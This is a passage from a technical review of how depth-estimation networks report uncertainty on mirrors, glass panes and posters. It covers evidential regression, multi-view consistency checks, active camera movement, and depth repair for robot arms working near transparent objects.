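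Some methods use agreement between networks as a training target. *Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) runs several stereo networks on surgical video and converts their variance into confidence labels for a single-image network. If all the stereo networks match the same reflection, the wrong depth gets a high-confidence label, and the single-image network learns to reproduce that confidence.

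### What evidential regression would need

Evidential regression is meant to output high epistemic uncertainty where the network has little evidence, without running several models. *Trust It or Not* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to 3D reconstruction. Its method, Trust3R, adds a small module to MASt3R, a successor to DUSt3R that computes a 3D point for each pixel of two images. The module outputs the parameters of a distribution over each point's position. The sum of two of these parameters, κ and ν, serves as the amount of evidence.

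The loss has two parts. The first is lower when the predicted distribution gives the labelled point a high probability. The second multiplies the squared error by κ + ν, so it penalizes strong evidence where the error is large. If a mirror is labelled with the depth of its reflection, a network that outputs that depth has zero error against that label, so the second part is zero and the loss does not penalize strong evidence.

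To do better than predicted variance on mirrors, Zhu and colleagues' method would need correct mirror labels, so that a wrong depth counts as an error, and image features that distinguish mirrors from the rooms they resemble. Even then, it could mark a point as unreliable but could not represent its depth as "2 m or 5 m", because its distribution has a single peak. Zhu and colleagues name strong reflections among the cases that this limit affects.

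On ordinary scenes, Trust3R does improve the ranking. The table averages results over two indoor datasets and KITTI. All the methods build on MASt3R.

| Method | AUSE (lower is better) | Rank correlation with error | Time per image pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASt3R's native confidence | 0.205 | 0.41 | 49 ms |
| Predicted variance | 0.187 | 0.42 | 70 ms |
| Trust3R | 0.168 | 0.49 | 81 ms |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 0.273 | 0.26 | 1,226 ms |
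| Ensemble of five | 0.092 | 0.46 | 317 ms |

The ensemble has by far the lowest AUSE, so disagreement between its models can be a good guide to error on average, but it fails when the models share a mistake.

### Five methods on Depth Anything V2

The comparison by Landgraf and colleagues asks which uncertainty method works best with a single-image foundation model. They fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 to output depth in metres and combined it with five methods:

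- **Learned confidence:** an extra output trained as a weight on the error, much like native confidence.
- **Predicted variance:** an extra output trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss.
- **Dropout:** the spread of ten passes through one network.
- **Sub-ensemble:** the spread of ten output modules that share one image encoder.
- **Flipping:** the spread of the depth maps for the original image, its left-right flip and its upside-down flip.

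They used four datasets: NYU Depth V2 (rooms), Cityscapes (streets), UseGeo (aerial photographs) and HOPE (household objects). HOPE is the hardest test of transfer, with about 49,000 synthetic training images and 457 real test images.

A depth counts as inaccurate if it differs from the true depth by a factor of more than 1.25, and a pixel counts as uncertain if its uncertainty is above the median for its image. The table shows the share of inaccurate pixels that were also uncertain, for the large version of the network. Random uncertainties would give a share of 50%.

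| Method | NYU Depth V2 | Cityscapes | UseGeo | HOPE | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned confidence | 27% | 49% | 48% | 43% | 57 ms |
| Predicted variance | 91% | 62% | 29% | 61% | 57 ms |
| Dropout | 80% | 58% | 67% | 58% | 570 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 73% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 132 ms |
| Flipping | 60% | 43% | 60% | 58% | 173 ms |

Landgraf and colleagues recommend predicted variance. It does best on three of the four datasets, takes no longer than the original network and has little effect on depth accuracy. But it does much worse than random on the aerial images. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that the large distances there inflated the loss, and they did not adjust the training settings to compensate.

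The 91% on NYU Depth V2 also needs qualification. The threshold marks half of every image as uncertain, so a robot using it would discard half its view. An estimate of 2.4 m for a mirror 2 m away counts as accurate. On HOPE, where the test images differ more from the training images, the score falls to 61%, not far above chance.

Flipping may be more useful on blank surfaces than these averages suggest. *ZeroStereo* (2025) also compares Depth Anything V2's output for an image and its left-right flip, and finds that the resulting confidence is typically low in textureless areas, along edges and on thin objects. But it shows this with example images and does not measure how well low confidence predicts errors.

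### An audit of seven reconstruction networks

Deng and colleagues examined the native confidence of seven released networks that compute 3D points from several images. They did not retrain the networks. The audit covers 168 combinations of network, dataset and output type, across 13 datasets that include rooms, streets and synthetic films.

The table gives the ratio of the actual error to the expected error, α/C, calculated from each confidence C. A ratio of 1 means the two match, and a ratio of 3 means the actual error is three times the expected one. The values are medians over the datasets.

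| Network | Rank correlation within images | Error ratio, least confident pixels | Error ratio, most confident pixels | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 71% |
| MonST3R | 0.47 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 50% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 29% |
| CUT3R | 0.45 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 40% |
| St4RTrack | 0.31 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 40% |
| StreamVGGT, scored against its training labels | 0.43 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 90% |
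| VGGT | 0.21 | 0.7 | 3.7 | – |

Within an image, higher confidence mostly goes with smaller errors. The median correlation within images is 0.43, and it exceeds the pass mark of 0.1 in 166 of the 168 combinations. But in half the combinations, more than 8% of the images have a negative correlation, which means that higher confidence tends to go with larger errors in those images.

The size of the uncertainty is much less reliable. It is off by a factor of 2.4 for the median combination, and it is usually too small. The mismatch also grows with confidence. For the typical combination, halving the expected error reduces the actual error by only about a third. This is bad for a robot, which acts on the pixels with the highest confidence.

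To find the cause, Deng and colleagues resumed training DUSt3R on one of its own datasets, and after about 300 updates the error ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.1. A newly trained confidence output was also accurate on the frames used for training, but remained overconfident on new ones. Training therefore reaches the optimum derived above, but that optimum applies only to the labels, scaling and data used in training.

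StreamVGGT gives the clearest evidence for the role of labels. It learned from the output of a teacher network instead of measured depth. Its confidence is close to calibrated against the teacher's output, but its errors against the true geometry are more than twice as large as its confidence implies. If the teacher places a mirror at the depth of the reflected scene, StreamVGGT can repeat that error with high confidence.

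Training often rescales the predicted scene to the right overall size before computing the error, so the confidence doesn't account for mistakes in overall size. Those mistakes matter to a robot that needs distances in metres. When measured with scale included, CUT3R's errors were 3.0 times the expected size on datasets where its training had also included scale, and 15.6 times on the others. The ratio of actual to expected error can also be higher on new scenes. St4RTrack's was 0.98 on scenes it had trained on and 6.05 on other scenes from the same datasets.

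Other uncertainty estimates were also inaccurate. Deng and colleagues computed 90% intervals from the spread of ten samples from the original Marigold, but these contained the true depth for only 17% to 41% of pixels. UniDepth V2, which predicts its own error directly, overestimated it by a factor of 3 to 34. A robot that relied on those predictions would reject many good depths.

### A correction that works for datasets but not for rooms

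Deng and colleagues propose correcting each expected error σ by replacing it with kσᵇ. They fit the constants k and b for each network and dataset on half of the scenes and test them on the other half. The median error ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.1, and the 90% intervals cover about 90% of pixels. When the constants come from the other twelve datasets instead, the median mismatch is a factor of 1.35.

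The correction is much less reliable for a single scene. Only about a third of the test scenes have coverage between 85% and 95%. Coverage in the rest is either too high or too low, and these errors cancel out in the average. Fitting one factor to each scene's true depth raises the share of scenes within that range to 87%, but a robot entering a new room has no true depth to fit to. None of the corrections tested without the scene's true depth came close to 87%.

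The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, because it gives every pixel with the same confidence the same new uncertainty. Suppose a network places a mirror 3 m too far away, but its confidence implies an error of 0.1 m. Multiplying this by 2.4 gives 0.24 m, still less than a tenth of the actual error.

### From a good average to a single mirror

On a favourable reading of both studies, ranking by confidence works fairly well, so confidence is useful on average even if its size is wrong. This is true for some tasks. Zhu and colleagues used Trust3R's uncertainty to weight points in a program that tracks the camera's position, and the position error fell by about 7%. The program combines thousands of points, so it benefits if the bad ones get less weight on average. Confidence that is only useful on average helps less with avoiding collisions, because a collision can depend on one region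 in the robot's path.

In *OptiGeo*, Liu and colleagues describe errors on glass and mirrors as local failures that need not spoil the geometry of the rest of the scene. Averages over all pixels can therefore be misleading. When predicted variance was used to flag errors on NYU Depth V2, about 4% of pixels were inaccurate and 9% of those were not flagged, which is less than 0.4% of all pixels. If these unflagged pixels were all in one image out of every 30, they would cover about a tenth of that image, enough for a large mirror.

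Very different patterns of flags could also produce the method's 91% score for flagging errors. If the flags were spread evenly, 91% of the pixels on every mirror would be flagged, and a robot could notice each mirror. If whole mirrors were either flagged or missed, 9 mirrors in 100 would have no flagged pixels.

The second pattern is more plausible for mirrors because all of a mirror's pixels depend on the same few clues, such as its frame. Landgraf and colleagues show a whole region going unflagged on an ordinary object, a chair, where flipping gave low uncertainty to a large error on the backrest.

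Neither study scores glass or mirrors separately. Doing so would be difficult because the reference depth in NYU Depth V2 and ScanNet, which Deng and colleagues use, comes from depth cameras. A mirror without a sensor reading is left out of the score, and if the sensor recorded the depth of the reflected room, a network that makes the same mistake is scored as accurate.

The closest published test appears to be a small one by Zhu and colleagues, on 32 scenes from Tricky24, a dataset with transparent and reflective objects. They tested whether low confidence or high uncertainty identifies the annotated transparent regions. MASt3R's native confidence had an AUROC of 0.45 and Trust3R's uncertainty 0.48, both slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A threshold that catches 95% of the transparent pixels also flags 91% of the other pixels with MASt3R and 88% with Trust3R, compared with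 95% for random flagging.

Zhu and colleagues correctly present this as an improvement over MASt3R, but neither output is usable as a warning. The test measures whether the uncertainty identifies transparent material, not whether it is high where the depth is wrong. The test also covers only a band a few pixels wide around the edge of each region, so it leaves out the middle of a pane, where a robot may have no frame in view.

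## Checking depth by moving the camera

A moving robot sees the same chair, wall or mirror from many positions, so it can check its depth estimates without knowing the true distances. If nothing in the scene moves, correct depth maps from different positions must put each point at the same place in the room, so if two maps disagree, at least one is wrong.

Depth estimates from different views can agree and still be wrong. In *Sharper Frames, Worse Rooms* (2026), which tests 3D reconstruction from selected photographs, agreement between views tended to rise with error. The rank correlation was positive in all nine captures and averaged 0.53. Photographs taken from nearly the same position produce similar depth estimates, whether or not those estimates are correct.

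### Measuring disagreement as the robot moves

Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM*, turn disagreement between views into an uncertainty for each pixel. Their method, UfM* (short for Uncertainty from Motion), works with an already trained single-image network and takes five steps for each new image:

1. Run the depth network once.
2. Divide the depth map into patches, with boundaries where the depth jumps, and fit a 3D Gaussian to each patch. The Gaussian has a mean position μ and a covariance Σ, which describes the patch's size and shape.
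3. Project the new Gaussians and those stored from earlier views onto the current image, using the camera's known motion. Pair the ones that overlap there.
4. Measure the 3D distance between the Gaussians in each pair, add it to a running average for that patch, and merge the pair.
5. Give each pixel an uncertainty based on the averages of the Gaussians near its 3D point.

Step 3 pairs patches by their overlap in the image to find those that should match, even if their depths differ. If the program paired patches by their 3D positions instead, it could treat a chair placed at 3 m in one view and 4 m in the next as two separate chairs and miss the inconsistency.

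The distance in step 4 is the squared Wasserstein distance:

W² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

The first term of W² measures how far apart the patches are, and the second measures how much their sizes and shapes differ. Suppose the network places a chair at 3.0 m and then at 3.4 m, with the same shape both times. W² is then 0.16 m², and the running average over two equally weighted views is 0.08 m², which is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.28 m.

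Sudhakar and colleagues trained networks on NYU Depth V2 and tested them on 100 video sequences from ScanNet. They measured calibration in two ways. First, they compared how often the true depth was within 25% of the estimate with the probability implied by the stated uncertainty. Second, they made a similar comparison for quantiles, for example checking whether 10% of true depths fell below the stated 10% quantile. The table gives the average gap for each measure, where lower is better.

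| Method | Gap, 25% interval | Gap, quantiles | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 0.24 | 0.19 | 10 mJ |
| Ensemble of ten, all run on every image | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1,857 mJ |
| UfM* with predicted variance | 0.13 | 0.13 | 61 mJ |
| UfM* with an ensemble, one network per image | 0.12 | 0.13 | 66 mJ |

UfM* with predicted variance lowers the calibration error by 24% to 28% compared with the ensemble. It uses about 3% of the energy and 0.02% of the memory that the ensemble needs to estimate uncertainty. It works on Depth Anything V2 without retraining, with gaps of 0.14 and 0.17. On a miniature car, it processed 30 images per second on a small Arm processor.

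Most of the gain comes from raising the uncertainty on errors that the ensemble missed, although UfM* also raises it on some correct depths. The method assumes a static scene and known camera positions, and it becomes less accurate as errors in those positions grow. The disagreement also can't exceed the range of depths that the network outputs, so on outdoor scenes very unlike the training rooms, the uncertainty stayed low despite very large errors.

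Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors that are consistent across views, which is its most important limit for glass and mirrors. *MonoInstance* (2025) has the same weakness. It combines an object's depth estimates from several views into one point cloud and assigns high uncertainty where the points are sparse. If every view contains the same error, the points will be dense in the wrong place.

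The ScanNet result cannot show how often this happens on mirrors, because the reference depth can contain the same error. *Reconstructing Scenes with Mirror and Glass Surfaces* (Whelan, Goesele and colleagues, 2018) shows ScanNet bathrooms where the scanner reconstructed part of the reflected room behind the mirror.

### Why mirrors and panes pass the check

A reflection in a flat mirror behaves like a solid scene. Let the mirror's plane be all points x with n·x + d = 0, where n is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. The reflection of a point x then appears at

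v = x − 2(n·x + d)n.

This formula does not include the camera's position, so the reflection of a stationary chair stays in one place however the camera moves. Distances between reflected points also equal the distances between the real ones. The reflected room is therefore rigid, and its image moves exactly as the image of a real room behind an opening of the mirror's shape would.

In the earlier example, the mirror is 2 m away and the reflected chair appears at 5 m. If the robot moves 1 m forward, the chair appears at 4 m. A network that outputs 5 m and then 4 m places the chair at the same point both times, so UfM* finds no disagreement, although both depths are 3 m too large. *NeRFs are Mirror Detectors* (2025) describes the same error in neural radiance fields, which learn a 3D scene from many photographs. They model the reflection as a separate scene, as if seen through a window.

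The scene behind a clean pane likewise moves almost exactly as it would through an open doorway. Refraction in 6 mm glass makes the scene appear about 2 mm closer, but this offset is nearly the same from every position in front of the pane.

A poster or screen is different because every point of the picture lies on one flat surface. The table shows what happens when a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels moves 10 cm sideways.

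| Surface 2 m away | Depth output by the network | Shift expected from that depth | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 5 m (reflected chair) | 14 pixels | 14 pixels |
| Clean pane | 6 m (wall behind it) | 12 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Poster of a corridor | 8 m (end of the corridor) | 9 pixels | 35 pixels |

Motion can therefore reveal the poster but not the mirror or the pane. Karim and colleagues derive how far the camera must move sideways to distinguish a flat picture from a real scene:

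B > δ / (f |1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂|)

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the apparent depths of two points in the picture, f is the focal length, and δ is the smallest difference in shift that the program can detect. If δ is 1 pixel, the camera has to move only 7 mm for a picture of a corridor that seems to run from 3 m to 8 m, but about 31 cm for a picture of buildings that seem to be 20 m and 22 m away.

Even on the poster, comparing depth maps gives only a weak warning. If the network outputs 8 m for the end of the corridor from both positions, the two estimates are only 0.3 m apart in the room, although the error is 6 m. Comparing the photographs shows the problem much more clearly, as a mismatch of 26 pixels.

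### What can reveal a mirror or pane

*Reflection-aware Generative Novel View Synthesis* suggests that some networks might be inconsistent, switching between predicting a flat surface and predicting a hole. If the network did this as the robot moved, UfM* would compare the surface at 2 m with the hole at 5 m and compute a W² of at least 9 m². UfM* could therefore flag some mirrors, but the published test results do not include how many.

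The mirror's edge is another clue. Whelan and colleagues look for a jump in depth between the reflected scene and the frame, or the wall around a frameless mirror. But *MVMD* (2026), a method for finding mirrors from several views, notes that windows and doors can produce similar jumps. A map of the room behind the mirror could also help, because the reflected chair might appear where the robot has already seen empty space or a different object.

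The robot's own reflection is stronger evidence, since an open doorway would not show it. Unlike the rest of the reflected room, it moves when the robot does. Whelan and colleagues made this reflection easy to detect by attaching a small illuminated tag to their scanner. The tag carries a mirror-reversed code, so the detector can read it only in a reflection. The reflecting surface lies halfway between the tag and its image, so one sighting is enough to locate the surface's plane.

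The method also works on glass, even though a pane typically reflects less than 10% of the light. The program classifies the surface as glass if the scanner measures an object behind it where the tag's reflection appears. The root-mean-square geometric error of the fitted planes was below 10 mm in 16 of 18 tests. The largest error, 29 mm, was for a slightly bent mirror. The tag's reflection has to be in view, which is likely when a robot drives straight at a mirror but less likely when it approaches at an angle.

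*MVGD-Net* (Lu, Huang and Yan, 2026) detects glass in video without a tag, using the fact that reflections and objects behind a pane move more slowly across the image than the frame around it. In the table above, the pane's frame would shift by 35 pixels and the wall behind it by 12. An open door produces the same difference, so the network also needs appearance to distinguish glass from an opening. It first estimates from appearance where the glass is, then filters out motion differences elsewhere.

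### Choosing a movement that can settle the question

Intervene3D, the method that Karim and colleagues propose, calculates whether a camera movement could reveal the surface. It starts with one image, a depth estimate and a region whose depth is in doubt, and considers four explanations:

- a real scene seen directly
- a flat picture or screen
- a flat mirror
- a clear pane with the scene behind it.

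All four fit the first image equally well. For each possible movement a, the program predicts where points in the region would appear under each explanation. The separability Δᵢⱼ(a) of explanations i and j is the root-mean-square distance between their predicted points, in pixels, plus a penalty for points that are visible under only one of them. The program abstains if

min over pairs (i, j) of [max over movements a of Δᵢⱼ(a)] < 1 pixel,

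which means that no available movement can separate at least one pair of explanations still under consideration.

Intervene3D scores each movement by the smallest separation it produces between any pair, and chooses the movement with the highest score. Suppose one movement separates three pairs by 20, 15 and 0.5 pixels, and another separates them by 6, 5 and 4. Intervene3D chooses the second, because the first leaves one pair undecided even though its total is higher.

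After the camera moves, the program compares the new image with the predictions and picks the explanation that fits best. An optional check rejects every explanation if even the best one is off by more than 2 pixels.

Karim and colleagues first tested this on simulated direct views, screens and mirrors, with camera movements of up to 30 cm and rotations of up to 10°. Intervene3D gave an answer for 61.0% of scenes, and all of those answers were correct. Choosing the movement with the highest total separation gave answers for only 43.1%, also all correct.

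Some scenes could not be resolved by any allowed movement, such as mirrors in which the robot's reflection never came into view. The version that uses total separation gave confident answers on 76.4% of these scenes with abstention switched off, and on none with it switched on. The absence of confident answers is partly by design, because the same calculation determines which scenes count as unresolvable and when the program abstains. But the program still gave no confident answers on these scenes when Karim and colleagues added noise to the point positions and depths.

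Adding panes makes the task much harder. The table shows the share of simulated scenes that at least one movement can resolve, first with a pane that only transmits light and then with one that also weakly reflects the robot.

| True scene | Pane does not reflect | Pane reflects weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct view | 0% | 48.1% |
| Screen | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Mirror | 69.3% | 25.2% |
| Clear pane | 0% | 22.7% |

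If the pane does not reflect, the program abstains on every pane and every direct view, so a robot that stopped whenever the program abstained would stop at every open doorway.

A weak reflection from a pane helps to distinguish it from an opening but makes mirrors harder to identify, because panes and mirrors then both reflect the robot and the simulation ignores the reflection's brightness. Confusing a pane with a mirror hardly matters for avoiding collisions, since either would stop the robot. A program that only had to decide between a solid surface and open space could abstain less often.

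Surfaces that none of the four explanations describes are a more serious problem. Karim and colleagues simulated a water-like surface that reflects half of the points and refracts the rest. One of the four explanations, usually the mirror, fitted within 2 pixels in about 96% of these scenes. The optional check therefore rejected only 4.2%, and the program gave a wrong answer on 64%. The check worked better on strongly curved mirrors, where it reduced wrong answers from 56.8% to 12.4%.

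### Tests on real posters, screens and mirrors

In the tests on real images, people had outlined the relevant region beforehand. The tests on existing datasets also used reference depth from outside that region to set the scale. A robot would have to get the outline and the scale some other way.

For printed sheets and posters, Karim and colleagues used photographs of the same scenes from several positions. Adding one view lowered the median error of the reported surface from 4.35% to 2.98%, and results improved for all twelve depth networks. In 9.3% of cases, the result was worse than the network's own depth. When the real-scene and flat-picture explanations placed the surface more than 2% apart, the program chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all of its errors, it classified a flat picture as a real scene.

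A small camera movement is often not enough to check depth. With only a stereo pair taken 6.3 cm apart, the program abstained on 69.8% of the cases, which included sheets, posters and monitors.

In the hand-held mirror test, Karim and colleagues attached a small light to the camera to make its reflection recognisable, then filmed a wall mirror, with printed markers in the scene to track the camera's position. The program marked down an explanation if the light's reflection was not where that explanation predicted. It identified the mirror correctly in 87.7% of cases when it chose the camera movement itself, 55.6% with the largest movement and 33.3% with a random one. The cases combine 27 regions with twelve depth networks, but all come from a recording of one mirror.

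Without such a light, the program could not distinguish mirrors from openings. It abstained on 75.8% of the 1,433 mirror regions from real video described earlier. It accepted a surface that was more than 10% off in 5.0% of all cases, down from 35.3%, entirely because it withheld answers. The robot would avoid many false depths but still not know where most of the mirrors were. The test contained no real openings, so it does not show how often a robot would stop unnecessarily.

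### Disagreement compared with a trained classifier

Karim and colleagues also tested whether simpler signals could predict which pictures and screens a depth network gets wrong. They scored each signal by AUROC, the fraction of failure-success pairs in which the failure has the higher warning score. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two failures score 0.9 and 0.3 and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

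Disagreement between two views had an AUROC of only 0.62 on printed sheets and 0.56 on posters. The test compared the same network's depth predictions at matching points in the two images of a stereo pair. The low scores are understandable, because a network that mistakes a painted corridor for a real one will often do so from both positions. The cameras were only 6.3 cm apart, so moving the camera farther might work better.

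A trained classifier scored much higher overall. Its AUROC was 0.891 on depth networks it had not seen in training, and 0.859 when the scenes were new as well. It combined several measurements for each region, including:

- how well the real-scene and flat-picture explanations fitted the second photograph
- how far the predicted depth was from a flat plane
- how much texture the region had, and how large it was
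- the network's own confidence
- how much the depth changed when the input image was altered.

The classifier needed examples labelled as failures or successes. These were the twelve networks' results on the 404 photographs described earlier, and labelling them required reference depth both inside and outside each picture.

These scores are not directly comparable with 0.56 and 0.62, because they pool all categories of picture. The networks fail far more often on posters than on monitors, so recognising a monitor is enough to predict success fairly well. Ranking the cases only by their category's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.76. On new scenes within a single category, the classifier scored 0.70 for sheets and 0.69 to 0.72 for posters. The classifier is still better than checking for disagreement, but by a much smaller margin than in the pooled scores.

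None of these scores covers mirrors or glass. For mirrors, a network trained to find them in a single image may give a more useful warning. Karim and colleagues ran HetNet, a mirror detector, on the 123 mirror photographs used to test the depth networks. It marked 96.7% of the mirrors with one of its two released sets of weights, but only 40.7% with the other. Karim and colleagues do not report how often HetNet marked an ordinary doorway as a mirror.

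## Robot arms among glass and metal objects

Robot arms in kitchens, laboratories and factories often work a few centimetres from glass or polished metal. Many of them locate objects with a depth camera, which can fail on both materials. Researchers have built networks that repair the camera's depth map before the arm moves, and these clearly help an arm to grasp a glass. It is less certain whether they also stop the arm from knocking over the glass next to it, because few experiments have counted collisions.

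### From a depth map to a collision

A typical planner turns a depth map into a path in four steps:

1. Convert each pixel into a 3D point, using the camera's calibration and position.
2. Divide the workspace into small cubes, called voxels. Mark the voxel that contains the point as occupied, and those between it and the camera as free. Voxels behind the point stay unknown.
3. Block every voxel within a safety margin of an occupied one.
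4. Search for a path that keeps the whole arm out of blocked voxels.

Suppose a drinking glass stands 40 cm from the camera, but the depth map shows the surface behind it, at 55 cm. Step 2 marks everything up to 55 cm as free, including the space the glass fills. If the stated uncertainty is a standard deviation of 1 cm and the margin is three standard deviations, step 3 blocks the space from 52 to 58 cm. The margin covers only 3 cm of the 15 cm error, so the planner can move the gripper into the glass.

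The stated uncertainty would have to be 5 cm for the margin to reach the glass. A fixed margin of 15 cm around every object would also reach it, but would close every gap narrower than 30 cm, so an arm could do little on a crowded table.

If the camera returns no reading on the glass, the program can't place a point there, and the voxels along that line of sight stay unknown. A cautious planner treats unknown voxels as obstacles and keeps the arm out of them. This doesn't protect against a plausible wrong reading, which marks the voxels as free. It also blocks space all the way from the camera, and the robot may need a second viewpoint to clear it. Some planners therefore treat unknown space as free, which makes a missing reading as dangerous as a wrong one.

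Further readings can make the map less accurate. Suppose a voxel's score rises by 2 for each reading that ends in it and falls by 1 for each reading that passes through it, and a positive score means occupied. If one frame in five gives the glass's true depth and the other four give the background's, the score falls by 2 every five frames. The map soon shows free space where the camera has repeatedly detected the glass.

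A network that fills a hole in the depth map with the depth of the background removes the protection that the hole provided, because it causes unknown space to be treated as free.

### ClearGrasp and the deletion of sensor depth

Sajjan, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *ClearGrasp*, started from the difference between missing and wrong depth. Highlights on a glass often cause missing readings, while its transparency lets the camera measure the background. Filling only the holes would keep the background readings and spread them into the holes. Their method instead discards all the sensor's depth on transparent objects and rebuilds it:

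1. One network marks the transparent pixels in the colour image, and the program deletes their depth.
2. A second network estimates which way the surface faces at each pixel. Refraction and highlights reveal a glass's curvature better than its distance.
3. A third network finds the edges where depth jumps, and distinguishes them from edges where an object touches its support.
4. An optimiser fills the deleted area, working inwards from the reliable depth around it.

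The optimiser minimises

E = 1000 E_D + 0.001 E_S + B E_N,

where E_D is the squared difference from the remaining sensor depth, E_S the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, and E_N the mismatch with the estimated surface directions. The factor B reduces the last term where depth probably jumps.

On real photographs, deleting the sensor's depth readings at pixels marked as transparent lowered the method's root-mean-square error on transparent objects from 5.4 cm to 3.8 cm. The first network found about 96% of the transparent pixels but also marked many opaque ones. Marking too many pixels is the safer mistake for a cautious planner, because deleting a good reading leaves unknown space, while keeping a false one makes occupied space appear free.

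Sajjan and colleagues then had a robot pick transparent objects from small piles, with 50 attempts per condition. The success rate rose from 64% to 86% with a suction gripper and from 12% to 72% with a two-finger gripper. The gain with the two-finger gripper, from 6 successes to 36, is far too large to be due to chance.

ClearGrasp gives no uncertainty estimate for the depth it reconstructs. If depth edges completely enclose an area, such as the inside of a glass's mouth, the surrounding depth does not constrain the depth inside, and the optimiser can assign it a random value.

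A later comparison found the rebuilt depth too inaccurate for tasks with little margin for error. In *Challenges of Depth Estimation for Transparent Objects*, Weibel, Sebeto and colleagues filmed 23 scenes of glass and plastic objects, then coated and scanned the objects to obtain their true shape. The depth camera was within 5% of the true depth (2 cm at a distance of 40 cm) on 43% of the object pixels. ClearGrasp raised this to 46%, and the best of three such methods raised it to 50%.

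The root-mean-square error fell much more, from 34 cm to between 7 and 11 cm, partly because the methods fill holes. They turn large errors and missing values into moderate errors, which may be small enough for a robot to grasp a bottle but would often exceed a 3 cm margin. A method that learns each scene from dozens of photographs reached 78%, but needed several minutes of training per scene.

### UA-Depth: repairing depth and uncertainty together

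*UA-Depth* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case so far that a network can both flag and correct unreliable depth on glass. The network takes a colour image and a depth camera's depth map, and outputs a corrected depth and an uncertainty for each pixel.

It first runs Depth Anything V2 on the colour image and scales the result to match the sensor, giving less weight to pixels where the two disagree. It keeps the sensor's depth wherever there is a reading and fills the holes with the scaled estimate. The starting uncertainty is 1 in the holes and, everywhere else, the relative difference between the two depths:

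U₀ = |D_mono − D_sensor| / D_mono

In the example, the sensor reads 55 cm on the glass. If Depth Anything V2 gives 41 cm, U₀ is 14/41, or 0.34, which is a useful warning. If the model also gives 55 cm, U₀ is zero, although both depths are off by 15 cm.

A recurrent network then updates the depth and the uncertainty together five times. Before each update, the current uncertainty determines the weights at each pixel for features from the colour image and from the sensor's depth. The network can therefore learn to rely less on the sensor where the uncertainty is high, and to adjust the weights as the depth changes.

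The training loss for the uncertainty U is

0.5 E/U² + 0.2 log U,

where E is the absolute depth error plus an error in the depth's slope, which makes the loss sensitive to object edges. Setting the derivative to zero gives U = √(5E). If the slope is right, a 1 cm error should produce an uncertainty of 0.22 and a 15 cm error one of 0.87, so an error 15 times as large gets only about four times the uncertainty. A planner cannot use U directly as a margin in metres, and Cao and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as a standard deviation.

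The training labels are better suited to glass than those used for most networks in earlier sections. Two of the three training sets, DREDS and HISS, are synthetic. The third, ClearPose, has 222,000 real images of transparent objects. According to Weibel and colleagues, its makers placed 3D models of the objects in each scene and adjusted them by hand until they matched the photographs. The labels therefore give the depth of the glass rather than that of the background.

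### Tests on eight new datasets

Cao and colleagues tested the network without further training on eight datasets that share no objects with the training data. It had the best average rank, 1.4, while the next two methods each averaged 3.1. On TransCG, which consists mainly of transparent and glossy objects, its average relative error on object pixels was 2.0%, compared with 2.8% for the best competitor. On GraspNet-Trans, a synthetic set with transparent and shiny objects, the error was 6.9%, compared with 9.2%. At 40 cm, an error of 6.9% is almost 3 cm, so the average error alone is nearly as large as the margin in the example.

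Errors were much smaller on metal parts in industrial bins. On ROBI, a set of highly reflective parts, the sensor returned no depth for 47% of object pixels, but the network's error was only 1.0%. OMNI-DC, a method that mainly fills gaps and relies on the existing readings, had an error of 0.6%. This suggests that the metal parts mostly caused missing depth, which is easier to repair than wrong depth. The sensors were industrial models, so a cheaper camera may do worse on the same parts.

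Cao and colleagues scored the uncertainty using AUSE, rank correlation and calibration. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error ranged from 0.29 to 0.67 across the eight datasets, and was 0.57 on TransCG. They also tested what happens when a user keeps only half of the object pixels. The table gives the share of the kept pixels whose depth is off by more than about 5%.

| Pixels kept | GraspNet-Trans | HouseCat6D (household objects) |
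|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain half | 21.7% | 3.5% |
| Random half | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Most uncertain half | 43.3% | 23.5% |

The uncertainty estimates help identify inaccurate pixels on both datasets. Discarding the more uncertain half of each object's pixels leaves only 13% of the inaccurate pixels on household objects, but a third of them on GraspNet-Trans. These figures combine all materials, so they do not show how many glass pixels are confidently wrong.

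The calibration varies too much across datasets and distances to set a margin. Cao and colleagues fitted one scaling factor on the training datasets and checked how often the true depth fell inside the resulting intervals. On TransCG, this rate differed from its target by 3 percentage points on average for objects 40 to 60 cm away. The gap was 29 points on GraspNet-Trans at 20 to 40 cm, and 40 points on HAMMER, another set of household objects, at 80 cm to 1 m.

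### Plausible wrong readings

Two of the tests suggest that the network does worst on the readings most dangerous to an arm. In the first, Cao and colleagues replaced the uncertainty that guides the updates with a constant map. This made the depth worse on most datasets, but on GraspNet-Trans it reduced the error from 7.0% to 5.5%. They attribute 77.5% of that difference to pixels where the sensor gave a biased reading, and on these pixels feeding the uncertainty back increased the error overall.

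In the second test, Cao and colleagues multiplied the sensor's depth by 1.1 in concentrated regions, which added false readings without creating any holes. On TransCG, the final error rose from 1.9% to 2.5% when these regions covered 10% of the valid pixels, to 4.9% at 30% and to 7.5% at 50%. If the false readings fell evenly on objects and background, and the network left them unchanged, they would add about 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. The actual increases were 0.6, 3.0 and 5.6 points, so the network seems to have corrected some of the false depth at 10% coverage and almost none at 30% and 50%.

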